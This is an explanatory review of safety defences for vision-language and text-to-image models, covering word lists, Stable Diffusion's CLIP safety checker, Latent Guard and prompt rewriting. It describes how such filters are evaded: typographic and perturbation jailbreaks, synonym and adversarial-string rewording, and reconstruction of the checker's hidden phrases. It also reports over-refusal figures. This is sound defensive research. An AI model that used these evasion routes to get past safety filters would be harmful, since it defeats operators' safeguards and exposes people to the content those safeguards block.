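# From Keyword Filters to Adaptive Input Transformation in Defences for Multimodal AI Systems

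## How images and text reach a multimodal model, and what a defence can change

Multimodal AI systems handle more than one kind of data, most often text and images. Research on defending them deals mainly with vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text, and text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written prompt. Developers want both to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for a crime or sexual images of a real person. Early defences were fixed filters, which block any input or output that matches a preset rule. These rules do not change with the input or the model. The simplest filter is the word list, which blocks prompts containing listed words or phrases. Many later defences change the input, or the model's internal representation of it, and then let the model answer.

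How well a defence can work depends a good deal on the form in which a request reaches the model. Suppose, as a harmless example, that someone photographs a bottle of drain cleaner labelled "POISON" and, in smaller print, "wait 15 minutes, then rinse". Under the photograph the person types, "How long should I wait before rinsing?"

### From photograph to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an openly released vision-language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook account, still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for the design. It has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text or images. A projection converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer.

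In symbols, the encoder $g$ maps the image $X_v$ to features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a learned matrix $W$ does the conversion:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Each vector in $H_v$ has the same length as a word embedding, so the language model can process the picture like a series of extra words. Later versions of LLaVA use a small neural network instead of the single matrix. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that in LLaVA-1.5 the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projection expands each vector to 5,120 numbers. The photograph of the drain cleaner therefore becomes 576 pseudo-words, next to perhaps ten real words from the typed question. The string "poison" appears in none of them. Whatever the model has picked up from the label's text is spread across the image vectors, and a word list applied to the typed question would check only a harmless sentence about rinsing.

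Liu, Li and colleagues trained the system in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they adjusted both $W$ and the language model, using 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about pictures. Refusal was not one of these three categories, so any refusals such a model produces presumably come mostly from the language model's earlier training on text.

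The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the image vectors, the question and the tokens already written. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other answer, and safety training raises the probability of an opening like "I'm sorry" after a harmful request. A defence can therefore sometimes restore refusals without any rule about content, by putting the request into a form on which that training still works.

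### From prompt to picture

For a text-to-image model, the nearest equivalent to the question about the label is a prompt such as "a photograph of a bottle of drain cleaner marked POISON, with rinsing instructions on the label". *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings. Generation then starts from random noise in a compressed grid, called the latent. At a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. A denoising network repeatedly estimates the noise in the grid and removes some of it. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

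The network acquires this ability from a guessing task. The developers add noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed training image, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to recover that noise from the noisy grid $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau_\theta(y)$. Training minimises the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

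The prompt enters through cross-attention. At each step, every position in the grid takes in a weighted mixture of the prompt's embeddings, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where the grid supplies $Q$ and the prompt supplies $K$ and $V$. The part of the grid that will become the label can therefore draw more on the embedding of "label" than on that of "bottle". Newer generators keep the same order of operations, though they often replace the original denoising network with a transformer, and some replace Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which accepts only 77 tokens, with a larger one, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes.

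The denoising loop produces a picture for any prompt, so a refusal has to come from a separate component that checks the prompt or the finished image. Stable Diffusion's safety classifier, for example, checks the finished image. The alternative is to retrain the generator so that it no longer renders a concept. It therefore makes good sense to appeal to "the model's own safety training" when discussing a vision-language model, but rather little sense for a plain text-to-image model.

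The distinction between the two designs has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built natively into a conversational model, which can refuse requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model policy checks before a request reaches the generator, and a monitor that checks both the input text and images and the generated picture.

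### Jailbreaks and three kinds of harmful input

Aligned behaviour, the aim of a model's safety training, means refusing harmful requests and helping with the rest. The drain-cleaner question is not a harmful request, so refusing it would also be a failure. A jailbreak is an input crafted to get past a model's safety mechanisms and produce output they should have prevented. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the word to the first iPhone in 2007, whose owners used it for removing Apple's restrictions. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) formulate the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker makes the output as harmful as possible while keeping the visible toxicity of the input under a threshold. This formulation assumes that a filter checks the input.

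Harm can enter a vision-language model in three ways. The most direct is an explicit written request, in which the text carries the harm and the image is incidental. The VLSafe test set, for example, pairs 1,110 malicious questions with innocent photographs, and the questions can be answered without looking at the photographs. A text filter at least receives the harmful content in such cases.

An image can also carry the request, while the typed text merely refers to the picture. The image may depict the subject, or it may be a typographic image, which contains the request as written text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, on eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of such requests. On average, the model's responses were harmless 85.0% of the time when the picture only depicted the subject and 48.1% of the time when the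 picture spelled it out. (The paper prints 31.7% as the second average, but its eight separate figures, and the gain it reports, give 48.1%.) The 85.0% figure somewhat overstates the model's safety. In one example in the paper, the response was harmless because the model had mistaken the picture for an ordinary computing project.

The remaining kind is the optimised perturbation, a pixel pattern computed to push a model towards a chosen behaviour. It need not contain a request that a person could read. The harmful question is usually in the text, while the pattern alters the embeddings that the encoder passes on. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between images generated to convey a request and images optimised to disturb the model. Both kinds exploit how poorly safety training on text carries over to images.

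A plain text-to-image model has no image input, so attackers manipulate the prompt. They either reword it or compute strings that pass the filter but that the text encoder still maps to the forbidden subject.

### Where a defence can act

Liu, Cui and colleagues place defences at four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. Splitting the input into words and pixels gives five points, and a defence can block or transform at each. The hidden states in the table are the intermediate values a network computes between its input and output.

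| Point | In the drain-cleaner example | Blocking | Transforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The typed question, or the prompt | Reject on a listed word | Rewrite the prompt, or add a safety instruction |
| Pixels | The photograph | Reject an image with statistically odd regions | Add or remove noise, or put a caption in the image's place |
| Embeddings | The 576 image vectors, or the encoded prompt | Reject if the encoding lies near a forbidden concept | Remove the forbidden part of the encoding |
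| Hidden states | Values inside the language model or the denoising network | Reject if they resemble those seen in attacks | Shift them towards refusal, or away from a concept |
| Output | The answer, or the finished picture | Withhold it | Rewrite the answer, or edit the picture |

Representation-level defences inspect or change a model's embeddings and hidden states instead of words or pixels. They require access to the model's internals, which people who use a model through a company's interface usually lack. Anyone who builds a product on top of a model can inspect or change the words, pixels and final outputs.

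Blocking does not change the model and only decides whether a request goes through. Liu, Cui and colleagues call this a "discriminative" defence and criticise it for flagging harmless inputs too often. A word list containing "poison" would block the prompt for the drain-cleaner picture. They contrast this with "transformative" defences, a broad class that includes retraining the model. Input transformation is a narrower category in which the defence changes the input before the model answers it.

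Transforming an input can remove information the user needs, and the user may not notice, as they would if the request were blocked. If a defence replaces the photograph with the caption "a bottle of drain cleaner on a kitchen counter", it omits the fifteen minutes, and the model will either guess or answer that it cannot tell. Gou and colleagues try to limit this loss by including the user's question in the captioning instruction, so that the caption keeps the details needed to answer it.

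### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Gou and colleagues describe their method as "adaptively" transforming unsafe images into text. The model first answers as usual. The system then prompts the same model to judge whether that answer is harmful. If it is judged harmful, the system replaces the image with a caption and the model answers again. The drain-cleaner photograph should pass through unchanged. This is an adaptive defence, meaning that its action depends on the input or on the protected model's response to it.

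Security researchers also describe attacks as adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of it. "Informed attacker" is a clearer name for that adversary. Many academic evaluations use attacks that are not designed around the defence under test, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. An adaptive defence may therefore never have been tested against an informed attacker.

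*Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends running several attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it. This is stricter than scoring each attack separately. If two attacks each succeed on a different 50 of 100 images, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on all 100.

### What the test scores count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test inputs that a judge, usually another model, says the protected model complied with. For a set $D_h$ of harmful pairs of image $x_i$ and text $x_t$, and a model $F$, Weng and colleagues write

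$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D_h|} \sum_{(x_i, x_t) \in D_h} \mathbb{I}\big(F(x_i, x_t)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. The harmless rate, which Gou and colleagues use, is the share of responses $d$ in a set $D$ that the judge finds safe:

$$\mathrm{HR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbb{I}_{\text{safe}}(d)$$

If one judge sorts the same responses into safe and harmful, the safe rate and the harmful rate add up to 1. Rates from different papers seldom do, because judges disagree. For one typographic attack, Weng and colleagues report average success rates over six models of 51.7% from one judge and 25.1% from another. OpenAI reports a similar measure for image generators, the share of deliberately difficult prompts that would have resulted in the user seeing an unsafe picture. This share was 1.09% for the better of its two Images 2.5 models.

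A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless rate. Over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, is the needed counterweight, and it is awkward to measure. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) separates a direct answer from a refusal and from a "safe completion", which helps while leaving out what is dangerous. Telling the person to wait fifteen minutes and wear gloves should not count as refusing. Cruder methods can get this wrong. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) counts refusals with a fixed list of phrases that includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", and accordingly treats its figures as upper bounds. (The instrument is itself a word list, with a word list's usual fault.)

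The choice of harmless questions used to test a defence also matters. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared refusals of harmless prompts sent with and without a blank image. The image made no difference to refusals of neutral prompts but considerably increased refusals of prompts that only sounded harmful. A defence tested only on questions about holiday snapshots could therefore appear to cause no unnecessary refusals and still block a harmless question about drain cleaner.

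OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generation on data from outside red-teamers (people hired to attack the system). Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to blocking prompts and outputs, reduced the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but increased over-refusal (refusing acceptable requests) from 5.9% to 14.4%.

A utility score measures how well the model performs ordinary tasks. Weng and colleagues use MM-Vet, a set of questions about pictures that test skills such as recognition, reading text and arithmetic. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1, and the score is the mean. The answer that omitted the fifteen minutes because of a vague caption would lower this score, even though it would count as harmless and not as a refusal. For generated images, the usual measures are the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower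 is better), and the CLIP score, which estimates how closely a picture matches its prompt.

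## 2021–2023: word lists and fixed concept checks in image generators

The first companies to open text-to-image models to the public put fixed filters on the prompt, the finished picture, or both.

### How a word list works

A word list first normalises the prompt, which means removing differences that do not change the words. It turns capitals into small letters, strips punctuation and accents, and reduces runs of spaces to one. It then searches the result for each entry on the list. If it finds one, the system refuses to generate a picture, and some services also warn the user. With $n$ for normalisation, $C$ for the list and $p$ for the prompt, the whole rule is

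$$\text{block}(p) \iff \exists\, c \in C \text{ such that } n(c) \text{ occurs in } n(p)$$

Which prompts a word list blocks depends on how the filter matches words. Suppose the list contains only "arrest", a word the image service Midjourney banned in 2023. Substring matching looks for those letters anywhere, so it blocks "an arresting sunset over the bay" and "a lightning arrester on a church roof". Whole-word matching allows both because "arrest" does not appear as a separate word. But it also allows "arrests" and "arrested" unless the list includes them, and it still blocks "a first-aid poster about cardiac arrest". Reducing every word to its stem before matching catches "arrests" and "arrested" without extra entries, but it also blocks the "arresting sunset" prompt again.

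Normalisation involves the same kind of trade-off. A stricter version also deletes spaces to catch listed words that users have split up. A list containing "gun" then blocks "a king under an oak tree", because "king under" becomes "kingunder".

These are all false alarms. Misses happen because people can describe one thing in many ways. A list containing "poison" blocks a prompt for a bottle of drain cleaner marked POISON but allows "a bottle of drain cleaner with a skull and crossbones on the label", which describes the same warning. Adding "skull and crossbones" would block the second prompt, but also prompts that use the phrase to describe a pirate flag. Adding "Gift", the German word for poison, would block English prompts for a birthday gift. Each new entry catches some misses and creates some false alarms, and the list cannot distinguish between them.

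A word list therefore assumes that the surface form of a prompt, the characters as typed, reveals whether the request is harmful. It gives a word the same verdict in every context, even when the user is asking for the thing to be left out. Midjourney's *No*, a help page, contains an innocent example. Users can end a prompt with "--no" and the things they do not want in the picture. The moderation system reads each word after "--no" independently, so "--no modern clothing", perhaps from someone who wants a Roman street scene, becomes "no modern" and "no clothing" and can trigger a warning. Midjourney advises users to name the clothes they do want. (The page refers to version 8.1 of the service, so word-by-word reading has outlived the banned-word list of 2023 in at least this one corner.)

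### Banned words at Midjourney and OpenAI

Midjourney's early users typed their prompts into the chat application Discord. In an early version of its *Community Guidelines*, the company required content to be "PG-13", prohibited adult content and gore, and told users, "We will block some text inputs automatically." It explained the forbidden categories in some detail but did not list the blocked words in the guidelines. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes Midjourney as banning certain words in prompts. In a later version of the guidelines, Midjourney warns that an input may break the rules even if the system does not block it, so automatic blocking only approximated the written policy.

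In March 2023, fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest, made with Midjourney, circulated on social media. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* that the company had added "arrest" to its list of forbidden words, which varied by country. It also noted that users could get round such bans fairly easily by rewording their prompts, and that Midjourney could not keep extending the list without severely limiting what its customers could make.

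In May 2023, Midjourney replaced word blocking with an AI moderator that read words in context, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. The moderator quickly scanned each prompt. If it raised an alert, the user could object, and a more powerful system would review the objection. Because this review was "quite expensive", Midjourney limited users to 25 objections a day, not counting successful ones. The company hoped that innocent prompts would have "an almost 100% chance" of getting through. Its stated complaint about the word list was thus mainly that it blocked too many prompts rather than too few.

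The evidence from OpenAI is less direct. The company began a limited preview of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It told users that it would not generate an image if its filters flagged a prompt or uploaded picture as a possible violation of its policies, which barred violent, adult and political content, among other categories. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), published on 18 May, reported that users had made over 3 million images and that the company had improved its text filters. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described the aim as blocking violations more effectively "while still allowing creative expression". OpenAI also began rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces.

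OpenAI did not disclose exactly which concepts it was blocking, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues complained in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The clearest sign that DALL·E 2's defences included word lists is in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which states that the company maintains "textual blocklists across a variety of categories", informed partly by its work on DALL·E 2. By then the lists were one of several layers. ChatGPT could refuse to pass on a request, classifiers checked the user's messages, ChatGPT rewrote the prompt, and another classifier checked the picture.

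OpenAI also recorded problems that help explain the extra layers. One was "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI regarded these as a weakness of input classifiers generally, so the problem is not limited to word lists.

Public figures were another problem, and the early model occasionally produced one whom the user had not named. In a trial of more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%, contained public figures. OpenAI extended its blocklist of names, which cannot catch a figure who is not named in the prompt, and added refusals in ChatGPT and an image classifier.

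The early model occasionally produced suggestive or borderline pictures from entirely innocent prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic in the park with snacks on a checkered blanket. Even a perfectly accurate prompt filter would have allowed these prompts, because the fault lay in the generator. Only a change to the generator or a check on the finished picture could help.

### Stable Diffusion's seventeen concepts

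Stable Diffusion had such a check, a safety checker that was added to the code only three days before the model's public release. Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August 2022, twelve days after announcing a controlled release to researchers. The checker had no documentation, so Rando and colleagues worked out how it operated from the source code.

The checker relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training pushes the embedding of a picture towards the embedding of its caption. A short phrase can therefore serve as a reference point for pictures. Once Stable Diffusion has finished a picture, CLIP's image encoder converts it into a vector $v$ of 768 numbers. The checker compares this with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each of them the text embedding of a phrase. It uses cosine similarity,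 which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each phrase has its own threshold $\theta_i$, and the user receives a black image if

$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert} > \theta_i \quad \text{for any } i \text{ from 1 to 17}$$

The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. A picture of an astronaut on a horse should stay below all of them.

Three further vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix appears to apply the 0.01 adjustment in the opposite direction, but only the description in the main text fits the adjustment's purpose.) Although the thresholds vary with the picture, this is still a fixed filter because the developers set the rule for changing them in advance.

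The developers published the vectors but withheld the phrases, saying they wanted to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues compared the vectors with CLIP embeddings of thousands of common and obscene words, and recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came close on the other two. A plain list later found in a repository of LAION, a group that assembles image datasets, confirmed the result. Every phrase concerned nudity or sex, such as "nude", "nsfw" and "explicit content", and the checker did not block pictures of violence or gore. A developer who built a product on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed from the name "safety checker" that it did.

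The Stable Diffusion checker is in effect a list of 17 entries that is applied to pictures instead of prompts. It is as fixed as a word list, but it examines an embedding rather than characters, so the user's choice of words has no direct effect on it, though it can fail in ways that a word list cannot. Whether a filter is fixed depends on its rule, and this is separate from whether it is surface-level, which depends on what the rule examines.

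Rando and colleagues found one of these by chance. They generated 15 pictures from the prompt "A photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool wearing a swimsuit", and the checker blocked 8, though none was explicit. When they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. One prompt and a handful of attempts are too few to give an error rate, but a sensible rule about nudity would treat all five prompts the same way. Rando and colleagues suggest that CLIP places pictures of Trump near the phrase "nsfw". The checker also flagged some abstract images. When a word list blocks "an arresting sunset", anyone who sees the list can find the cause and fix it. With the checker, a developer can find out which phrase an image matched, but not why CLIP places the image near that phrase.

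Another limitation is that the check uses a single vector for the whole picture, so if only a small region is objectionable, the rest of the scene dominates the embedding. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing the picture into parts and checking each one.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with DALL·E 3. Its image classifier also begins with a frozen CLIP encoder, but a small trained model replaces the comparisons with stored phrases. OpenAI tested it on 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The first version caught 1.6% of them (one picture). OpenAI then tuned the training settings, cleaned the labels, added training images with an offensive patch pasted into an innocent scene, and ran the classifier on three crops of each picture. The detection rate rose to 78.1% (50 pictures), while the false alarm rate on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. Using embeddings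 instead of words evidently still leaves a lot of work, much of it in choosing the right training examples.

### How much a word list catches

Most of the evidence so far consists of individual cases, but *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested a word list on a large scale. Its dataset, CoPro ("Concepts and Prompts"), contains 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote unsafe captions of no more than 20 words, each of which had to contain the exact word for its concept. The model then wrote a safe counterpart to each caption, for example changing "a man gets murdered" to "a man gets kissed".

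The researchers also made two altered versions of the unsafe captions. The synonym version replaces the concept with a word of similar meaning. The adversarial version replaces it with a computed string that the generator's text encoder maps to the same place as the original. The three resulting test sets, called explicit, synonym and adversarial, have different unsafe prompts but the same safe ones.

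Latent Guard, the paper's own method, compares prompts with listed concepts in a learned embedding space. It was trained on 578 of the 723 concepts, and the other 145 appeared only in validation and testing. The explicit test set has 8,172 unsafe and 8,172 safe prompts for the training concepts, and 9,826 of each for the held-out concepts, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

There were four baselines. The word list blocked a prompt if it contained any listed concept as a substring. CLIPScore and BERTScore used embeddings from ready-made encoders to measure how close a prompt was to each listed concept. The fourth was a language model with 7 billion parameters, which judged whether a prompt was unsafe without being given the list. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly.

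| Test set | Word list | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training concepts, explicit | 0.805 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Training concepts, synonym | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| Held-out concepts, explicit | 0.895 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 0.482 | 0.572 | 0.594 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
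| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 0.494 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

On explicit prompts about held-out concepts, the word list beat every other method, including the one the paper introduces. On explicit prompts about the training concepts, it came second. A word list is not trained, but the paper used different lists for the two sets of concepts, with 578 entries for the training concepts and 145 for the held-out ones. The longer list may do worse on explicit prompts because more entries produce more accidental matches in safe captions, though the paper does not test this.

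The advantage disappears when the unsafe prompts use synonyms. The safe prompts are the same in all three conditions, so the list raises the same false alarms each time, and the entire drop in accuracy comes from unsafe prompts that it no longer blocks. Its accuracy of 0.482 on prompts split evenly between safe and unsafe implies that it blocked a slightly larger share of the safe prompts than of the reworded unsafe ones. The longer list does a little better, at 0.549. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues attribute its limited success to luck, since the synonym for one concept is sometimes another entry on the list. Accuracy combines misses with false alarms, so none of these figures is a detection rate.

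CLIPScore and BERTScore score far below the word list on explicit prompts and only between 0.549 and 0.594 on synonyms, even though both compare embeddings, which might be expected to help with synonyms. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues explain that the other words in a prompt influence its embedding too much. The Stable Diffusion checker has much the same problem with a small region in a large scene. The language model, which doesn't rely on matching, scores almost the same on synonyms as on explicit words. It scores higher still on the adversarial strings, perhaps because they look odd. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

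The explicit test overstates how well the word list works, because its captions had to contain the listed word, while real users can phrase a request without it. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues also ran all five methods on two existing collections, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++, which mixes inappropriate prompts with ordinary captions. With the 578 concepts as its entries, the word list scored lowest on both, at 0.472 and 0.485. When they generated pictures from Unsafe Diffusion, automatic detectors classified 47.1% as inappropriate without any filter and 31.5% with the word list. A reduction of about a third is useful from a filter so easy to run, but the list is not adequate on its own.

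A prompt in CoPro is labelled "unsafe" if the language model wrote it around a listed concept, whether or not the resulting picture would be objectionable. One of the concepts is "alcoholic", and one of the unsafe prompts describes a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. When Stable Diffusion generated pictures from the explicit unsafe prompts, the detectors flagged only 23.2% of them, although Liu, Khakzar and colleagues caution that such detectors may be less accurate on synthetic images. CoPro is therefore good evidence of whether a filter recognises a concept under another name, but weaker evidence of how many harmful pictures the filter would prevent. A word list may also score well on CoPro because of refusals that a user would reasonably resent.

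Newer systems still have the weakness that the synonym test exposed. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, found that ordinary rewording got past the filters of several image generators, with success rates of up to 74.47%. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues nevertheless recommend a word list as the first check in a longer series, because it uses very few resources and complements a check on meaning.

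## 2023–2026: checking and rewriting prompts by meaning

A word list misses synonyms because it compares characters. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built Latent Guard to fix this by comparing embeddings instead. The operator still lists the forbidden concepts and can add one, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining.

### How Latent Guard compares a prompt with a concept

An image generator's text encoder already turns each prompt into embeddings, one per token. Latent Guard runs the same encoder over the listed concepts. Because the other words in a prompt can drown out the one that matters, a small extra network weights each token by its relevance to the concept. It uses cross-attention, the same operation by which an image generator draws on its prompt. The concept $c$ supplies the queries $Q$, and the prompt $p$ supplies the keys $K$ and values $V$:

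$$h_{p,c} = M\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V\right)$$

The paper's version runs 16 such attention operations in parallel, and the learned linear layer $M$ combines them. Another linear layer converts the concept into a vector $h_c$. Because $Q$ depends on the concept, the same prompt gets a different embedding for each entry on the list. With $D_{\cos}$ for cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), $C$ for the list and $\gamma$ for a threshold, the rule is

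$$\text{block}(p) \iff D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma \text{ for at least one } c \in C$$

Suppose the list contains only "murder", with $h_c = (1, 0)$, and the threshold is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single attention operation, leaves out $M$, and gives each token a two-number value. "A", "man", "gets" and "kissed" have the value (0, 1), "murdered" has (1, 0), and "slain" has (0.8, 0.6).

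Suppose the four words in "a man gets murdered" have relevance scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, and the weighted sum of the values is (0.81, 0.19). Its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is about 0.97, so the distance is 0.03 and the system blocks the prompt. The table adds two prompts, one ending in "slain" (score 2) and the other in "kissed" (score 0).

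| Prompt | Weight on last word | Prompt vector | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man gets murdered | 0.81 | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.03 | Blocked |
| a man gets slain | 0.61 | (0.49, 0.76) | 0.46 | Blocked |
| a man gets kissed | 0.17 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | Allowed |

If all four words had equal weight, the first prompt would be at (0.25, 0.75), a distance of 0.68, and would pass. The synonym is only narrowly caught, since a threshold of 0.4 would let it through.

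### What the training contributes

Real embeddings are not arranged this conveniently, so the extra network has to learn the arrangement. It trains on the pairs in CoPro, which match each unsafe caption with a safe counterpart. Contrastive training pulls a concept's vector towards the caption that contains it and pushes it away from that caption's safe counterpart, the other safe captions in the batch, and unsafe captions about other concepts. The text encoder, which has 63 million parameters, stays frozen. The extra network has 1.3 million parameters and takes about half an hour to train on one graphics card.

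Liu, Khakzar and colleagues measured the results partly by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a method ranks a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the threshold. These are the figures for the concepts used in training:

| Method | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
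|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Latent Guard without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 |
| Latent Guard trained without safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| BERTScore | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 |
| CLIPScore | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |

Cross-attention matters less than one would expect from the design, except on adversarial strings. The safe prompts matter much more. Training without them lowers the AUC on synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607, barely above BERTScore, which was not trained for this task. This may be because the only negative examples left are unsafe captions about other concepts, so the network learns to tell murder from theft but is never trained on a prompt that contains neither.

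For concepts absent from training, the full system's AUC is 0.944 on explicit prompts, 0.913 on synonyms and 0.915 on adversarial strings, so the learned matching evidently carries over to new concepts. Its accuracy on CoPro is lower than these AUCs might suggest, and a plain word list was more accurate on explicit prompts about new concepts. Accuracy depends on a single threshold for all the test sets, and the best threshold for synonyms is probably not the best one for explicit words.

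The check adds little computation because the generator has to encode the prompt anyway and the operator can compute the concept vectors in advance. With 578 concepts, a check takes about 1 millisecond, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language-model baseline, and uses about 13 megabytes of memory. In tests with up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest setting took about 35 milliseconds.

Latent Guard still depends on its list. On the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, it classified 79.4% correctly with the full list, 60.0% with a random half and 54.8% with a tenth. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues present this as proof that operators can control the system through the list. That is fair, but it also means that the system generalises from each entry to closely related concepts, not to other kinds of harm that nobody listed. A classifier with the same architecture but no list scored 73.7%, higher than Latent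 Guard with half its list.

Detectors classified 47.1% of the pictures from Unsafe Diffusion as inappropriate without a filter, and 2.9% with Latent Guard. But blocked prompts count as blank pictures in this test, and about a fifth of the prompts were misclassified, so some of that reduction probably came from blocking harmless requests.

### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

When Latent Guard blocks a prompt, the user gets no picture. OpenAI had already tried an alternative with DALL·E 3 in October 2023, when it had ChatGPT rewrite prompts before passing them to the generator. The rewriting added detail to vague prompts, which made for better pictures, and brought prompts into line with OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. In one example, the rewrite changed "Lebron James as a jockey" to "A professional basketball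 player as a jockey" but kept the setting and the painting style.

OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 synthetic prompts that asked for public figures, and none of the pictures showed one. An early version had produced public figures in 2.5% of its pictures. The improvement cannot be attributed to rewriting alone, because the launch version also included OpenAI's other new safeguards.

A harder test shows more clearly how much each part contributed. OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that had been likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure. In the remaining 36.5%, the user received a picture without one, and these are the only cases in which rewriting could have kept the public figure out. Blocking therefore stopped most of these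 prompts, even though the system was designed to transform them.

Some innocent prompts, such as the picnic prompt, led to suggestive pictures. When OpenAI's image classifier detected one, the system submitted the same prompt again with a flag that made the classifier steer the denoising away from such pictures. This defence is adaptive in a fairly strict sense, since it responds to the generator's output. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%, though OpenAI does not give the rate before the change.

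Developers who used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service also had their prompts rewritten. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* explains that a language model applied a "safety and quality system message" to the prompt, and that a content filter checked the result before the generator ran. Microsoft now says that existing DALL·E 3 deployments no longer work and directs developers to OpenAI's newer gpt-image models.

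Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured rewriting by itself in *PromptGuard*. One of their baselines was POSI, a language model trained to turn unsafe prompts into safe ones for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator. POSI reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 39.21% to 27.88%, averaged over four categories of unsafe prompt, but raised the time per picture from 1.38 to 6.15 seconds.

### A learned instruction that nobody can read

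PromptGuard, Yuan and colleagues' own method, avoids the second model. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, an instruction from the operator that comes with every conversation. A plain text-to-image model treats all text as a description of the picture, so an instruction like "do not show violence" has little effect. PromptGuard instead searches for an embedding that has the effect of such an instruction. This embedding, called a soft prompt, acts like an extra word at the end of every prompt but corresponds to no actual word.

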